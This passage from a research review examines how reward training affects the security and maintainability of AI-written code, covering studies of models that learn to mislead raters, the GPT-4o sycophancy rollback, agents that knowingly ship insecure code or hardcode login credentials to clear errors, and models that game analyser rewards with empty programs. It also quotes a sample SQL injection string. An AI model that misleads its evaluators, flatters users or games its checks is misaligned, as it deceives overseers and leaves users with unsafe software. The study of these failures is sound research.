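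They recommend examining a model's outputs after training on the corrected reward, and tracking their length, confidence and flattery along with their accuracy. For code, a developer would also need to count vulnerabilities. Input checks and error handling add lines, so a penalty for length could make programs less secure even if security itself had no effect on the reward model's scores.

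## What training on ratings does to a model

A scorer's mistakes matter more once a model is trained on its scores, because the model can learn to produce whatever the scorer overrates. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on imperfect rewards, then tested how well raters could tell right outputs from wrong ones. They measured correctness, not security, but the tasks were hard enough that raters missed many errors in the time they had.

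### Rewards that stop where a rater stops

In the reading task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a comprehension test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and the other on user votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers.

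In the programming task, a model wrote Python programs for puzzles from APPS, a benchmark with about 34 tests per puzzle. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. There were too few human verdicts on such programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues based the reward on a pilot in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward was 1 if a program passed the benchmark's two easiest tests for its puzzle and 0 otherwise. It correlated with raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

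After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write their own tests and run the code. All the raters earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
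|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. In programming, approval and the raters' error rate both rose by about 14 points. Since approving a correct program lowers the error rate and approving a wrong one raises it, these matching increases mean that nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs.

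The raters worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs as on the untrained model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten students made more errors after the model was trained, although with so few people the result only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Programs that were harder to check

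The trained model's wrong programs often passed all the raters' tests, even though training had never used those tests. In one example, the worse program did better on the rater's tests. The trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, while the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first one the rater wrote.

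The trained model also avoided the mistakes raters looked for first. In a puzzle about giving change to a queue of cinema customers, the starting model's program examined the banknotes of the two previous customers without checking that there had been two. Raters spotted this easily. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious fault and passed all five tests the rater wrote.

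The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Raters who could not follow the logic relied on testing instead, and these programs tended to pass their tests. The change in structure is some of the most direct evidence that training on visible functionality can lower a latent quality, since tangled code is usually harder to maintain. But both measures are rough, and Wen and colleagues reported them only for incorrect programs.

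Fooling people cannot be the reason the model learned to write tangled code. No rater took part in the training, and the two tests gave the same reward to clear and unclear programs. The loss of clarity must have been a by-product, perhaps of handling simple cases one by one instead of solving the general problem.

### Rewarding true correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, given only for the right answer in the reading task and only for passing all the tests in programming. Raters judged a random 160 of the original 250 questions in each task. This time correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters' acceptance of wrong outputs also rose far less than it had after training on the imperfect rewards.

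Approval was low for different reasons in the reading and programming tasks. In reading, the reward depended only on the answer, so training did not push the model to improve its arguments, and unconvinced raters often chose "unsure". In programming, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better.

A developer who compared these models only by approval could easily have preferred the ones that had not improved. The harm seems to have come from gaps in the reward, because the same learning method did much less damage when the reward was complete.

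### The dispute over the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiment. They found that it cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models did not see the passage, so they could reward an argument for being plausible but not for being true. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

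They then gave the full passage to the model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. To see how much the full passages mattered, they went back to the shortened ones but kept the other changes. The model then learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, since a rater in a hurry cannot check a long passage either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned this design choice. The reading result is now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. It is closer to the case of a latent quality, where the scorer lacks the relevant facts. But a coding model usually knows how to write a safe database query, whereas the model in the reading task mostly had no way to find the right answer.

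The programming result has held up better, partly because nobody has rerun the experiment. Training truncated about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit encouraged dense code. The model trained on all the tests presumably worked under the same limits but misled raters less, so the limits alone probably don't explain the raters' errors. The limits could still explain the tangled code, because Wen and colleagues did not report how readable the other model's programs were.

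Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They add that training on user feedback has already had this effect in deployed products.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

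OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It gave more detail on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

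A small increase in the weight given to users' ratings can make training encourage flattery. Suppose the main signal takes off one point for flattery and users' ratings add two. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total reward, flattery loses 0.4 points overall. If they make up 40%, it gains 0.2. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own.

Training can also magnify a slight bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if raters favour answers that accept their premises, the reward model scores agreement more highly, and training then increases agreement even with false premises. Suppose users choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeable answer's reward is higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20 points. With a drift penalty β of 0.1, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of an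 agreeable answer by about e², or 7.4. If the starting model wrote agreeable answers half the time, the trained model would write them 88% of the time.

The same calculation applies to good qualities. Even if raters chose the secure program only 55% of the time, training on their choices would push a model strongly towards security, provided that no visible feature pushed the other way and training came close to the optimum.

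Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable user data. Its release process did not include an evaluation for sycophancy at the time.

This is a real case in which users' immediate approval differed from what OpenAI thought was good for them. It is less clear whether that approval also went against the users' own informed preferences, because some people may want flattery even when they recognise it. OpenAI also did not isolate the effect of the ratings. It called its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, including to the model's memory of past conversations.

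Flattery was also easy to notice once many people were using the model, and OpenAI saw the problem within days. A rise in injection flaws could stay hidden much longer.

### Training on pairs of programs

Two studies trained models directly on preferences about code. Both used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which does without a separate reward model. It gives each output a score based on how far training has changed the model's probability of writing it:

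score = β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

The training algorithm puts the scores of the preferred and rejected outputs into the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability of the observed preference, and adjusts the model to raise that probability. Every score starts at 0, so the formula initially gives 50%. If β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, the gap between their scores becomes 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, and the formula gives about 53%.

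DPO does not use the separate reward model that RLHF does, but it still depends on what raters can detect. If raters cannot tell secure programs from insecure ones, neither method teaches the model to favour one over the other.

Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the preferred outputs and ignores the rejected ones. They tested both methods on six qualities: correctness, security, code smells (signs of deeper problems), efficiency, complexity and conciseness. For security, they took working solutions to APPS puzzles and inserted vulnerabilities, which gave them 3,145 pairs of safe and unsafe programs. The table shows the percentage of code that the CyberSecEval benchmark judged secure before training, and the change in percentage points after each kind of training on these pairs:

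| Model | Secure before training | DPO | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.4% | +3.5 | +12.9 | +13.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 71.7% | +1.6 | +14.0 | +14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 75.3% | +1.3 | +13.6 | +13.0 |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 71.2% | +1.2 | +13.0 | +13.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 72.1% | +0.6 | +12.8 | +12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.2% | +1.7 | +16.6 | +16.2 |

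Fine-tuning raised security by about 14 points on average, and DPO alone by less than 2. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to DPO comparing two outputs without requiring the preferred one to become more likely. In their example, a model can give three answers, with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%, and the first is ranked above the second in the training data. DPO can meet its objective by changing these probabilities to 20%, 0% and 80%. If the third answer is also insecure, training has only replaced one insecure program with another.

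Among the other qualities, fine-tuning alone was usually best for correctness and code smells, where the examples already included a fully satisfactory answer. Fine-tuning followed by DPO did better for efficiency and conciseness, where a better program than any of the examples might exist. DPO alone sometimes did harm. It lowered the proportion of Magicoder's working programs that were free of code smells from 85.7% to 80.7%, even though the training pairs were chosen to reduce code smells.

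Despite the paper's title, no person judged these pairs. Tools and inserted faults determined which program in each pair was better, so the experiment shows that a model can learn about security from preferences that reliably reflect it. Even that conclusion needs a control, because solutions to algorithmic puzzles rarely contain vulnerabilities, and imitating any collection of them might make a model's code look safer.

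In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) separated functional requirements, such as correct results, from non-functional ones, such as readability and style. They trained raw and instruction-following versions of five models, using DPO and BoNBoN, which trains a model to imitate the best of several attempts. In the functional pairs, the preferred program had passed its tests and the rejected one had failed. Separate pairs covered the non-functional qualities, and GPT-3.5 scored the resulting code out of 10.

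Sivapiran and Uddin conclude that non-functional qualities improve more consistently than functional ones, but their scores support this only in part. DPO raised the instruction-following version of Llama 3 8B from 5.42 to 6.53. The other four instruction-following models either changed by no more than 0.03 points or got worse. Among the code-specialised models, the raw CodeLlama 7B gained the most, 75%, but this was a rise from 0.48 to 0.84, which is still a very low score.

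Training for correctness was riskier. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the instruction-following Llama solved 61.0% before training and 56.1% after DPO. The functional and non-functional pairs were separate, so this drop does not show that the model traded correctness for readability. The GPT-3.5 scores are also fairly coarse. In a check on 200 problems, they came within three points of a person's score, on a ten-point scale, 85% of the time.

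The scored qualities did not include security, although Sivapiran and Uddin's own example of better code is a function that hashes passwords instead of saving them in plain text.

### The missing experiment

None of this directly tests whether raters' neglect of security makes a model's code less secure. In a direct test, raters would judge pairs of programs in the ordinary way, then judge the same pairs again after learning about any vulnerabilities. The second judgments would approximate their informed preferences. Researchers would train two identical copies of a model, one on each set of judgments, then give both copies and the original model new tasks and attack the resulting programs.

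If training on the ordinary judgments left security unchanged and training on the informed ones raised it, raters' neglect of security would have prevented an improvement. The models of competing effort predict a worse result, in which training on the ordinary judgments lowers security below its original level. Security might also rise in both copies if raters tend to like secure code for other reasons.

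No published experiment appears to have made this comparison, though several include parts of it. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) first trains a model to write secure code and explain the risks, then trains it on pairs in which the secure program is always the preferred one. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses a reward model for vulnerabilities instead of raters' preferences.

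*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) comes closest in design, because it compares copies of the same models that differ only in their security reward. When a static analyser supplied the reward, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.1 for code that was both working and secure. With the paper's own method, it scored 68.7. But all six versions rewarded security in some form, so none shows what happens when the feedback ignores security. Experiments with simulated hindsight also change what raters know, but they don't test code security.

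The missing experiment would not need much computing power. Yin and colleagues' DPO training on security pairs took about three and a half hours per model on a machine with four graphics processors. Judging the pairs would take longer. At nine minutes a pair, the pace of the CodePrefBench developers, one person would need about 470 hours to judge 3,145 pairs once. Researchers would also need about 1,400 programs from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the proportion of secure programs from 70% to 65%, and several training runs to rule out luck.

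Yin and colleagues trained the same six models on pairs that favoured shorter programs, but reported security only for the models trained on security pairs. An easier, partial test would be to run the security benchmark on the models trained for conciseness, to see whether rewarding a visible quality makes code less safe.

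## Security and maintainability of code from deployed agents

Researchers can test how often a released coding agent writes code that is insecure or hard to change, even if they don't know how developers trained the agent. Finding the cause is harder, because most agents have learned from a mixture of human code, test results and people's ratings, and developers rarely publish the proportions.

### A benchmark built from human mistakes

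In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the SusVibes benchmark from security mistakes that human programmers had made. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and accepting an agent's code with little review. The study first appeared in December 2025, and its revised version has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects.

Each task is based on a vulnerability that a project's developers repaired. Zhao and colleagues took the version just before the repair and had an AI agent delete the vulnerable feature. Another agent wrote a request describing what the feature should do, without mentioning the security risk. The agent under test receives the project and the request, and must write the missing feature.

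Two sets of tests check the result. The functional tests existed before the developers repaired the vulnerable code, and the developers added the security tests with the repair. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both. They also read every security test and revised any that might have rejected a safe solution just because it differed from the developers' repair.

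One task asks for the function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used web framework. The secure version does dummy work when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. Claude 4 Sonnet's version returned immediately in that case. An attacker could time the responses to discover which usernames exist, but nobody logging in would notice anything wrong.

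Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three agent frameworks, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent solved the most tasks, 57.0%, but only 11.8% with code that was also secure. About 84 of its 106 working solutions, or 79%, had a vulnerability. The twelve combinations of model and framework produced working and secure solutions for between 3.8% and 12.9% of tasks.

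The 79% comes from tasks where a human programmer had already implemented each feature insecurely, so it is not a general rate for agents' code. The original programmers would score zero on security. The result still shows that a user who accepts whatever passes the functional tests would accept a lot of insecure code on tasks like these.

In October 2026, Kadam reran SusVibes with much newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each frontier model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests, so it wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet's gap had been 45 points.

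There was probably more progress over the year than the gap suggests, because the gap is a share of all tasks, including those an agent fails. Four out of five of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions were insecure. If a newer model solved 85% of the tasks, a gap of 41 points would mean that about half of its working solutions were insecure. Kadam also found that more generally capable models passed the security tests more often. Since the gap varied by only six points among the frontier models, the insecure share of working code was probably smaller for the stronger ones.

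The comparison between the two years is only approximate, because results depend on the agent framework as well as the model. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 57.0% of the tasks in SWE-agent but 41.4% in Claude Code.

### An audit of 200 public applications

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), first published in June 2026, audits software that people had built with agents and put online. Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for the traces that two products, Claude Code and Lovable, leave in a project, and found 74,800 repositories. They removed trivial projects, tutorials and the like, then kept only applications in which an AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines. Of the 9,041 applications left, 984 were web applications that anyone could visit, and they drew 200 of these at random.

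Two AI agents, each working with two sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 reports. Deng and colleagues merged duplicate reports and dropped flaws that an AI had not introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then tried a harmless attack on the live application for each candidate, which cut the number to 1,287. Finally, two of the researchers checked these independently and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

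Two outside security researchers examined 20 of the applications without seeing the reports and found no flaws the audit had missed.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the typical vulnerable application had six. Deng and colleagues rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical severity. The most common kind was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they shouldn't be able to. It affected 64% of the applications. Injection flaws, like the one in the unsafe login function, affected 54%.

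The audit did not compare these applications with ones that people had written themselves. Half of the 9,041 applications went from first to last commit in little more than a week, and most software that people wrote that quickly might also have flaws. The sample also covers only two products and only projects whose owners had published the code. The 91.0% is good evidence that insecure applications reach the public, but weak evidence of how much the agents worsened security.

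### Objective defects

Deng and colleagues also studied how each vulnerability arose, using the code, its comments and the project's history. They attributed 63.4% to "knowledge defects", where neither the agent nor the user recognised a security requirement, and 13.5% to "memory defects", where an agent forgot a task it had postponed or protected only part of the program.

The remaining 23.1% were "objective defects", in which the agent put an immediate goal, such as getting a feature to work, ahead of security. There were two types:

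- Demo-oriented design (174 vulnerabilities): the agent built something insecure into the plan because it was good enough to show. One application stored users' access tokens in the browser after "encrypting" them with base64, an encoding that anybody can reverse. A comment said this was for a demo.
- Side effects of fixing a function (100 vulnerabilities): the agent got rid of a visible error by weakening a protection. When one application's login service kept failing, the agent added a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code.

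One would expect objective defects from an agent that has learned to satisfy people who judge by what they see. But the label describes only the code, not how the agent was trained. A user may also have asked for a demo and later put it online, in which case the agent gave them what they wanted at the time.

The 23.1% figure could be too low, because only some shortcuts leave evidence. If an agent knows that a page needs an access check and omits it without comment, the result looks like a knowledge defect.

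### Risks that agents recognised

Deng and colleagues tested what agents know by rebuilding 70 of the situations in which an agent had introduced a vulnerability and having newer models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family do the same work. They ran each situation three times with each of eight combinations of model, prompt and security instructions. The agent introduced the same or a similar vulnerability in 434 of the 1,680 runs (25.8%).

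The researchers then read the logs of those 434 runs. In 90 of them (20.7%), the agent had explicitly recognised the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often adding a warning, comment or recommendation instead of fixing the problem. The 20.7% comes from laboratory runs, so it does not apply to the 200 public applications. It is also a minimum for these runs, since an agent may recognise a risk without mentioning it.

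### Code that agents keep extending

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests maintainability by having agents build programs and extend them repeatedly. Its 36 problems have 196 stages in total. At each stage the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but cannot see the earlier conversation or the tests. One problem begins with a tool for searching Python files, and later stages add other programming languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific rules throughout the program at the start has to rewrite much of it.

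Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity piles up in a few functions. It starts from a weight for each function:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is roughly the number of branches plus one. Erosion is the share of total weight in functions with complexity above 10.

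Suppose a program has one large function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, which weighs 200, and ten small functions of 25 lines with a complexity of 4, which weigh 20 each. Erosion is 200/400, or 50%. If the agent adds a feature by extending the large function to 144 lines and a complexity of 30, that function's weight rises to 360 and erosion rises to 64%. If the agent writes three more small functions instead, erosion falls to 43%. A user who runs the program may see no difference between the two versions.

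Erosion rose over the course of 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity over 75.5%. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240, with the same pair of branches repeated for each of seven options. The table compares the agents' code with 473 human-run Python projects:

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, average over 15 models | 0.68 | 0.44 |
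| GPT-5.5, the best model | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid wasteful code | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Human projects | 0.34 | 0.19 |

When its prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5 wrote code that was less eroded than the average human project's. However, the number of stages at which its program passed every test fell from 29 to 18. The prompt mostly lowered the starting level of erosion, and the code usually kept declining at about the same rate as it did without the prompt.

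Orlanski and colleagues found that erosion grew five times as fast in agents' code as in the human projects. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because each stage adds a substantial feature to a young program, while a human commit may change a few lines of a mature one. Erosion and verbosity are also only indications of maintainability. The cost of each stage more than doubled between the first and the last, but the programs and their specifications were also growing, so the decline in structure may not be the reason.

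Many developers care about these qualities. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) reports on industry workshops where practitioners put maintainability and readability first and warned that generated code might add to the work that projects put off.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, measured how software projects changed after a team member began using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They identified 806 GitHub projects by the settings files that Cursor users add, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had no such files. They compared how the two groups changed over the same months to remove trends that affected both.

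In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain had disappeared after two months. Adoption also raised static analyser warnings by 30% on average and code complexity by 42%, and both remained higher over the six months that He and colleagues studied.

More code brings more warnings. When He and colleagues adjusted for each project's monthly growth, Cursor no longer had a detectable effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. Most of the extra warnings therefore seem to come from writing more code, while some of the complexity comes from how the new code is written.

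Projects whose warnings or complexity rose also tended to add less code in the following month. This is some of the little evidence that such measures predict slower development later, although a team might also add less code because it is tidying up. He et al. doubt that the slowdown was large enough to cancel the early gain in speed, and think many developers simply grew frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

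The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, so the results reflect much weaker models than today's. The settings files also show only that somebody tried Cursor, not how much of the code it wrote.

### Better models write safer code

Kadam compared thirteen models that were current in October 2026, from small open models to the strongest commercial ones, and found that security and maintainability improve with general ability. As a measure of ability, Kadam used programming contests held too recently for any of the models to have seen the problems. A correlation of 1 would mean that a quality rises exactly in step with contest results, and 0 that the two are unrelated:

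| Measure | Correlation with contest results |
|---|---|
| Working and secure web back ends (BaxBench) | 0.97 |
| Working and secure short programs (CWEval) | 0.95 |
| Security warnings per thousand lines | −0.97 |
| Maintainability warnings per thousand lines | −0.96 |
| Speed of short programs (EvalPerf) | 0.22 |
| Speed of short programs (Mercury) | 0.15 |

The three commercial models wrote working and secure back ends 56% to 59% of the time, while the three smallest open models did so 26% to 33% of the time. On larger projects, stronger models also produced less erosion in SlopCodeBench.

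BaxBench and CWEval give a program credit only if it works, so a model that only got better at writing working code would score higher on both. The drop in warnings per thousand lines does not have this problem, though the warnings cover only what the analysers can detect. Together, the two results make it hard to argue that training is making models' code less secure overall.

An earlier comparison by Zhao and colleagues was less encouraging. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the fewest SusVibes tasks overall, but on the tasks that all four models solved, it had the highest share of secure solutions, at 30%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro had 21% and Claude 4 Sonnet 18%. These shares come from small samples, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks in any framework.

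Kadam concludes that efficiency does not rise with ability, but this applies only to benchmarks that time ordinary solutions to short problems. On GSO and SWE-fficiency, which ask agents to make existing software faster, scores rose almost exactly in step with success on long engineering tasks. Stronger models are evidently better at writing fast code when speed is the task.

### Human code, missing knowledge and unstated requirements

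Models wrote insecure code before developers trained them on people's ratings. The first version of GitHub Copilot, from 2021, used a model that OpenAI had trained on public code without preference feedback. In one study that Kadam reviews, about 40% of the 1,689 programs that Copilot wrote for high-risk situations were vulnerable. In another, researchers tested Copilot in situations where people had once written vulnerable code, and it reproduced the vulnerable version more often than the repaired one. Training on human code is therefore enough to produce the problem, and preference feedback can at most explain why later training has not removed it or has made it worse.

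Missing knowledge is the next candidate, and the replays by Deng and colleagues test it well because they change one thing at a time. The baseline was a short request to GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of its family. "Hidden rules" are security requirements that the request did not state, such as checking on the server that a user has permission to see a page. The table shows how often the vulnerability came back:

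| Change from the baseline | All 70 cases | Hidden rules | Objective defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 24.2% | 37.7% |
| Asked for code ready for production | 11.0% | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Added security instructions | 11.9% | 9.1% | 17.4% |
| Asked the agent to review its changes | 23.8% | 24.2% | 31.9% |
| Gave detailed technical instructions | 45.7% | 36.4% | 55.1% |
| Used a weaker model | 39.5% | 40.9% | 42.0% |
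| Used a stronger model | 26.2% | 24.2% | 29.0% |

Asking the agent for production-ready code removed three-quarters of the flaws that came from hidden rules, even though the request did not mention any particular vulnerability. The model must already have known most of these rules. Asking it to review the changes, without hinting at security or production use, made little difference. Similarly, in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, people who were asked only to review the code missed most of the flaws.

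Knowledge still matters for weaker models and harder flaws. The rate fell from 39.5% with the weakest GPT-5.6 model to 25.7% with the middle one, although the strongest did no better. In SusVibes, every prompt already included a general reminder about security. When Zhao and colleagues also named the type of vulnerability to avoid, Claude 4 Sonnet's share of tasks with a working and secure solution rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and 73% of its working solutions were still insecure. A reminder cannot help much with a flaw like the Django timing leak if the model does not identify how the leak would arise.

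The effect of the production prompt suggests that unstated requirements are a major cause of the more ordinary flaws. This is compatible with the explanations about training, because training determines whether an agent meets requirements that the user did not state. For example, a user who asks for a customer database seldom adds that customers should not be able to read one another's records. If the reward gave security as much weight as informed users would, an agent would presumably treat an application meant for the public as a production system by default.

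Detailed technical instructions made the agents less secure, apparently because they followed the instructions more literally and used their own judgment less. Training a model to please the person giving instructions could cause this, but so could training it to imitate obedient answers.

### Test rewards or people's ratings

Either test rewards or preference feedback could teach an agent to neglect security, and the 90 runs in which an agent recognised a risk and carried on fit both explanations. The two kinds of training should differ in their effect on qualities that a reader can see, because a rater who reads the code may prefer tidy code, while tests reward tidy and untidy code equally.

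Test rewards therefore seem the more likely cause of erosion. A main function that repeats the same pair of branches seven times would probably bother a rater who read it. However, users of coding agents often judge the finished program without opening the files, and their ratings would then have much the same effect as a test.

Differences between developers suggest that training choices matter. Orlanski and colleagues found that average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. Both model families became better at solving the individual stages over the same period, so greater ability does not by itself produce better structure. Neither company has published enough about its training to show what made the difference.

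Verbose code is consistent with both explanations. Reward models' bias towards longer answers could contribute to it, and Kadam points out that GRPO, a learning algorithm often used with test rewards, also lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. Nobody has measured how much either effect contributes.

The sizes of the gaps give some support to the explanation based on what raters can see. On FrontierCode, where maintainers set conditions for code quality that a careful reader can check, frontier models lost only 1 to 8 points for poor quality. The gap between function and security on SusVibes was about 40 points. But SusVibes consists entirely of features that human programmers had got wrong, so we would expect a larger gap there however the models were trained.

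Across Kadam's thirteen models, security improved more than the speed of ordinary programs. This is hard to explain if improvement depends mainly on what raters can see, because the CodePrefBench developers were better at judging efficiency than security. Stronger models may write safer code because safe methods, such as database placeholders, are part of competent programming. Speed may have improved less because a slow solution to a short problem still passes its tests unless they have a strict time limit.

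## Adding verifiers to the feedback

Just as a strict time limit makes a test sensitive to speed, a verifier can bring other latent qualities into the feedback. For the two login functions, the verifier could be a script that types `validuser' OR '1'='1` into the name field and records whether the login succeeds. Developers can use the result in several ways:

- Show it to raters before they choose.
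- Add it to the reward, alongside the preference score.
- Set it as a minimum, so that preferences decide only between programs that pass.
- Score each criterion separately, with the verifier supplying the security score, and combine the scores afterwards.

Showing raters the verifier's result stays closest to informed preference, because someone who only wants a throwaway script can still pick the unsafe function. If the result goes into the reward instead, the developer decides for every user how much security matters.

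### Sums and thresholds

Let p be the preference score that a reward model gives a program, and let v be 1 if the program passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. A weighted sum is

R = p + c × v

where c is the number of preference points that a pass is worth. A threshold is

R = p if v = 1, and R = −10 if v = 0

where −10 stands for any number below the lowest preference score. With c set to 1, three versions of the login function might score as follows:

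| Version | Preference score | Verifier | Weighted sum | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and plain | 1.0 | pass | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe and plain | 1.0 | fail | 1.0 | −10 |
| Unsafe and polished | 2.5 | fail | 2.5 | −10 |

Under the sum, the safe version beats an equally plain unsafe one, but 1.5 points of polish are enough to outweigh the injection vulnerability, whereas under the threshold no amount of polish can make up for it.

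Raising c to 2 puts the safe version ahead again, at 3.0 against 2.5, but only until training adds another half point of polish. A sum works like a threshold only if c is larger than the range of preference scores. Since training pushes those scores up, a value of c that is large enough at the start may later be too small.

Thresholds have drawbacks too. A false alarm vetoes a good program, such as one that uses SHA-1 only to find duplicate files. A program gets no credit for being safer than the minimum. And if every attempt at a task fails the verifier, they all score −10, so the model cannot learn which came closest.

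### Rewarding a clean analyser report

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, tested a weighted sum they call REAL, which involves no raters. Half of the reward is the share of unit tests a program passes, and the other half is a quality score of 1 if an analyser finds no fault and 0 otherwise. A program that does not run gets −1.

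For security, they wrote an analyser that traces whether user input can reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query, without passing through a safeguard. For maintainability, they used MyPy, which checks Python functions for missing or contradictory declarations of the types of value they accept and return.

They trained models of three sizes on each half of the reward alone and on both together. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 85 database tasks:

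| Reward | Working | No flaw found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Analyser only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Tests and analyser (REAL) | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

The tests-only result is some of the clearest evidence that rewarding visible functionality can push a latent quality below its starting level. The model solved many more tasks, but the number of programs without a detected flaw fell from 75 to 5. The two smaller models showed the same pattern, so a single unlucky training run probably doesn't explain the drop. The reward came from tests rather than people, but raters who only ran the programs would have given much the same feedback.

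The size of the harm depends on the task. On a broader set of security problems, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs without a detected flaw fell only from 39.0% to 34.8% after tests-only training. Tests-only training also hardly changed how often the two larger models' code got a clean MyPy report.

Limited effort does not obviously explain the collapse on database tasks, since placeholders are no harder to write than pasted values. Pasting values may have had a slight advantage on the tests, and training may then have magnified that advantage.

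Rewarding quality alone failed in a different way. In early experiments on another dataset, the model learned to write empty programs or only comments, which contain nothing for an analyser to flag. In the later comparison, on the maintainability tasks, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained only on the analyser's score got a clean report 99.8% of the time, but its share of working programs fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. The drop was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 59.0% to about 56%.

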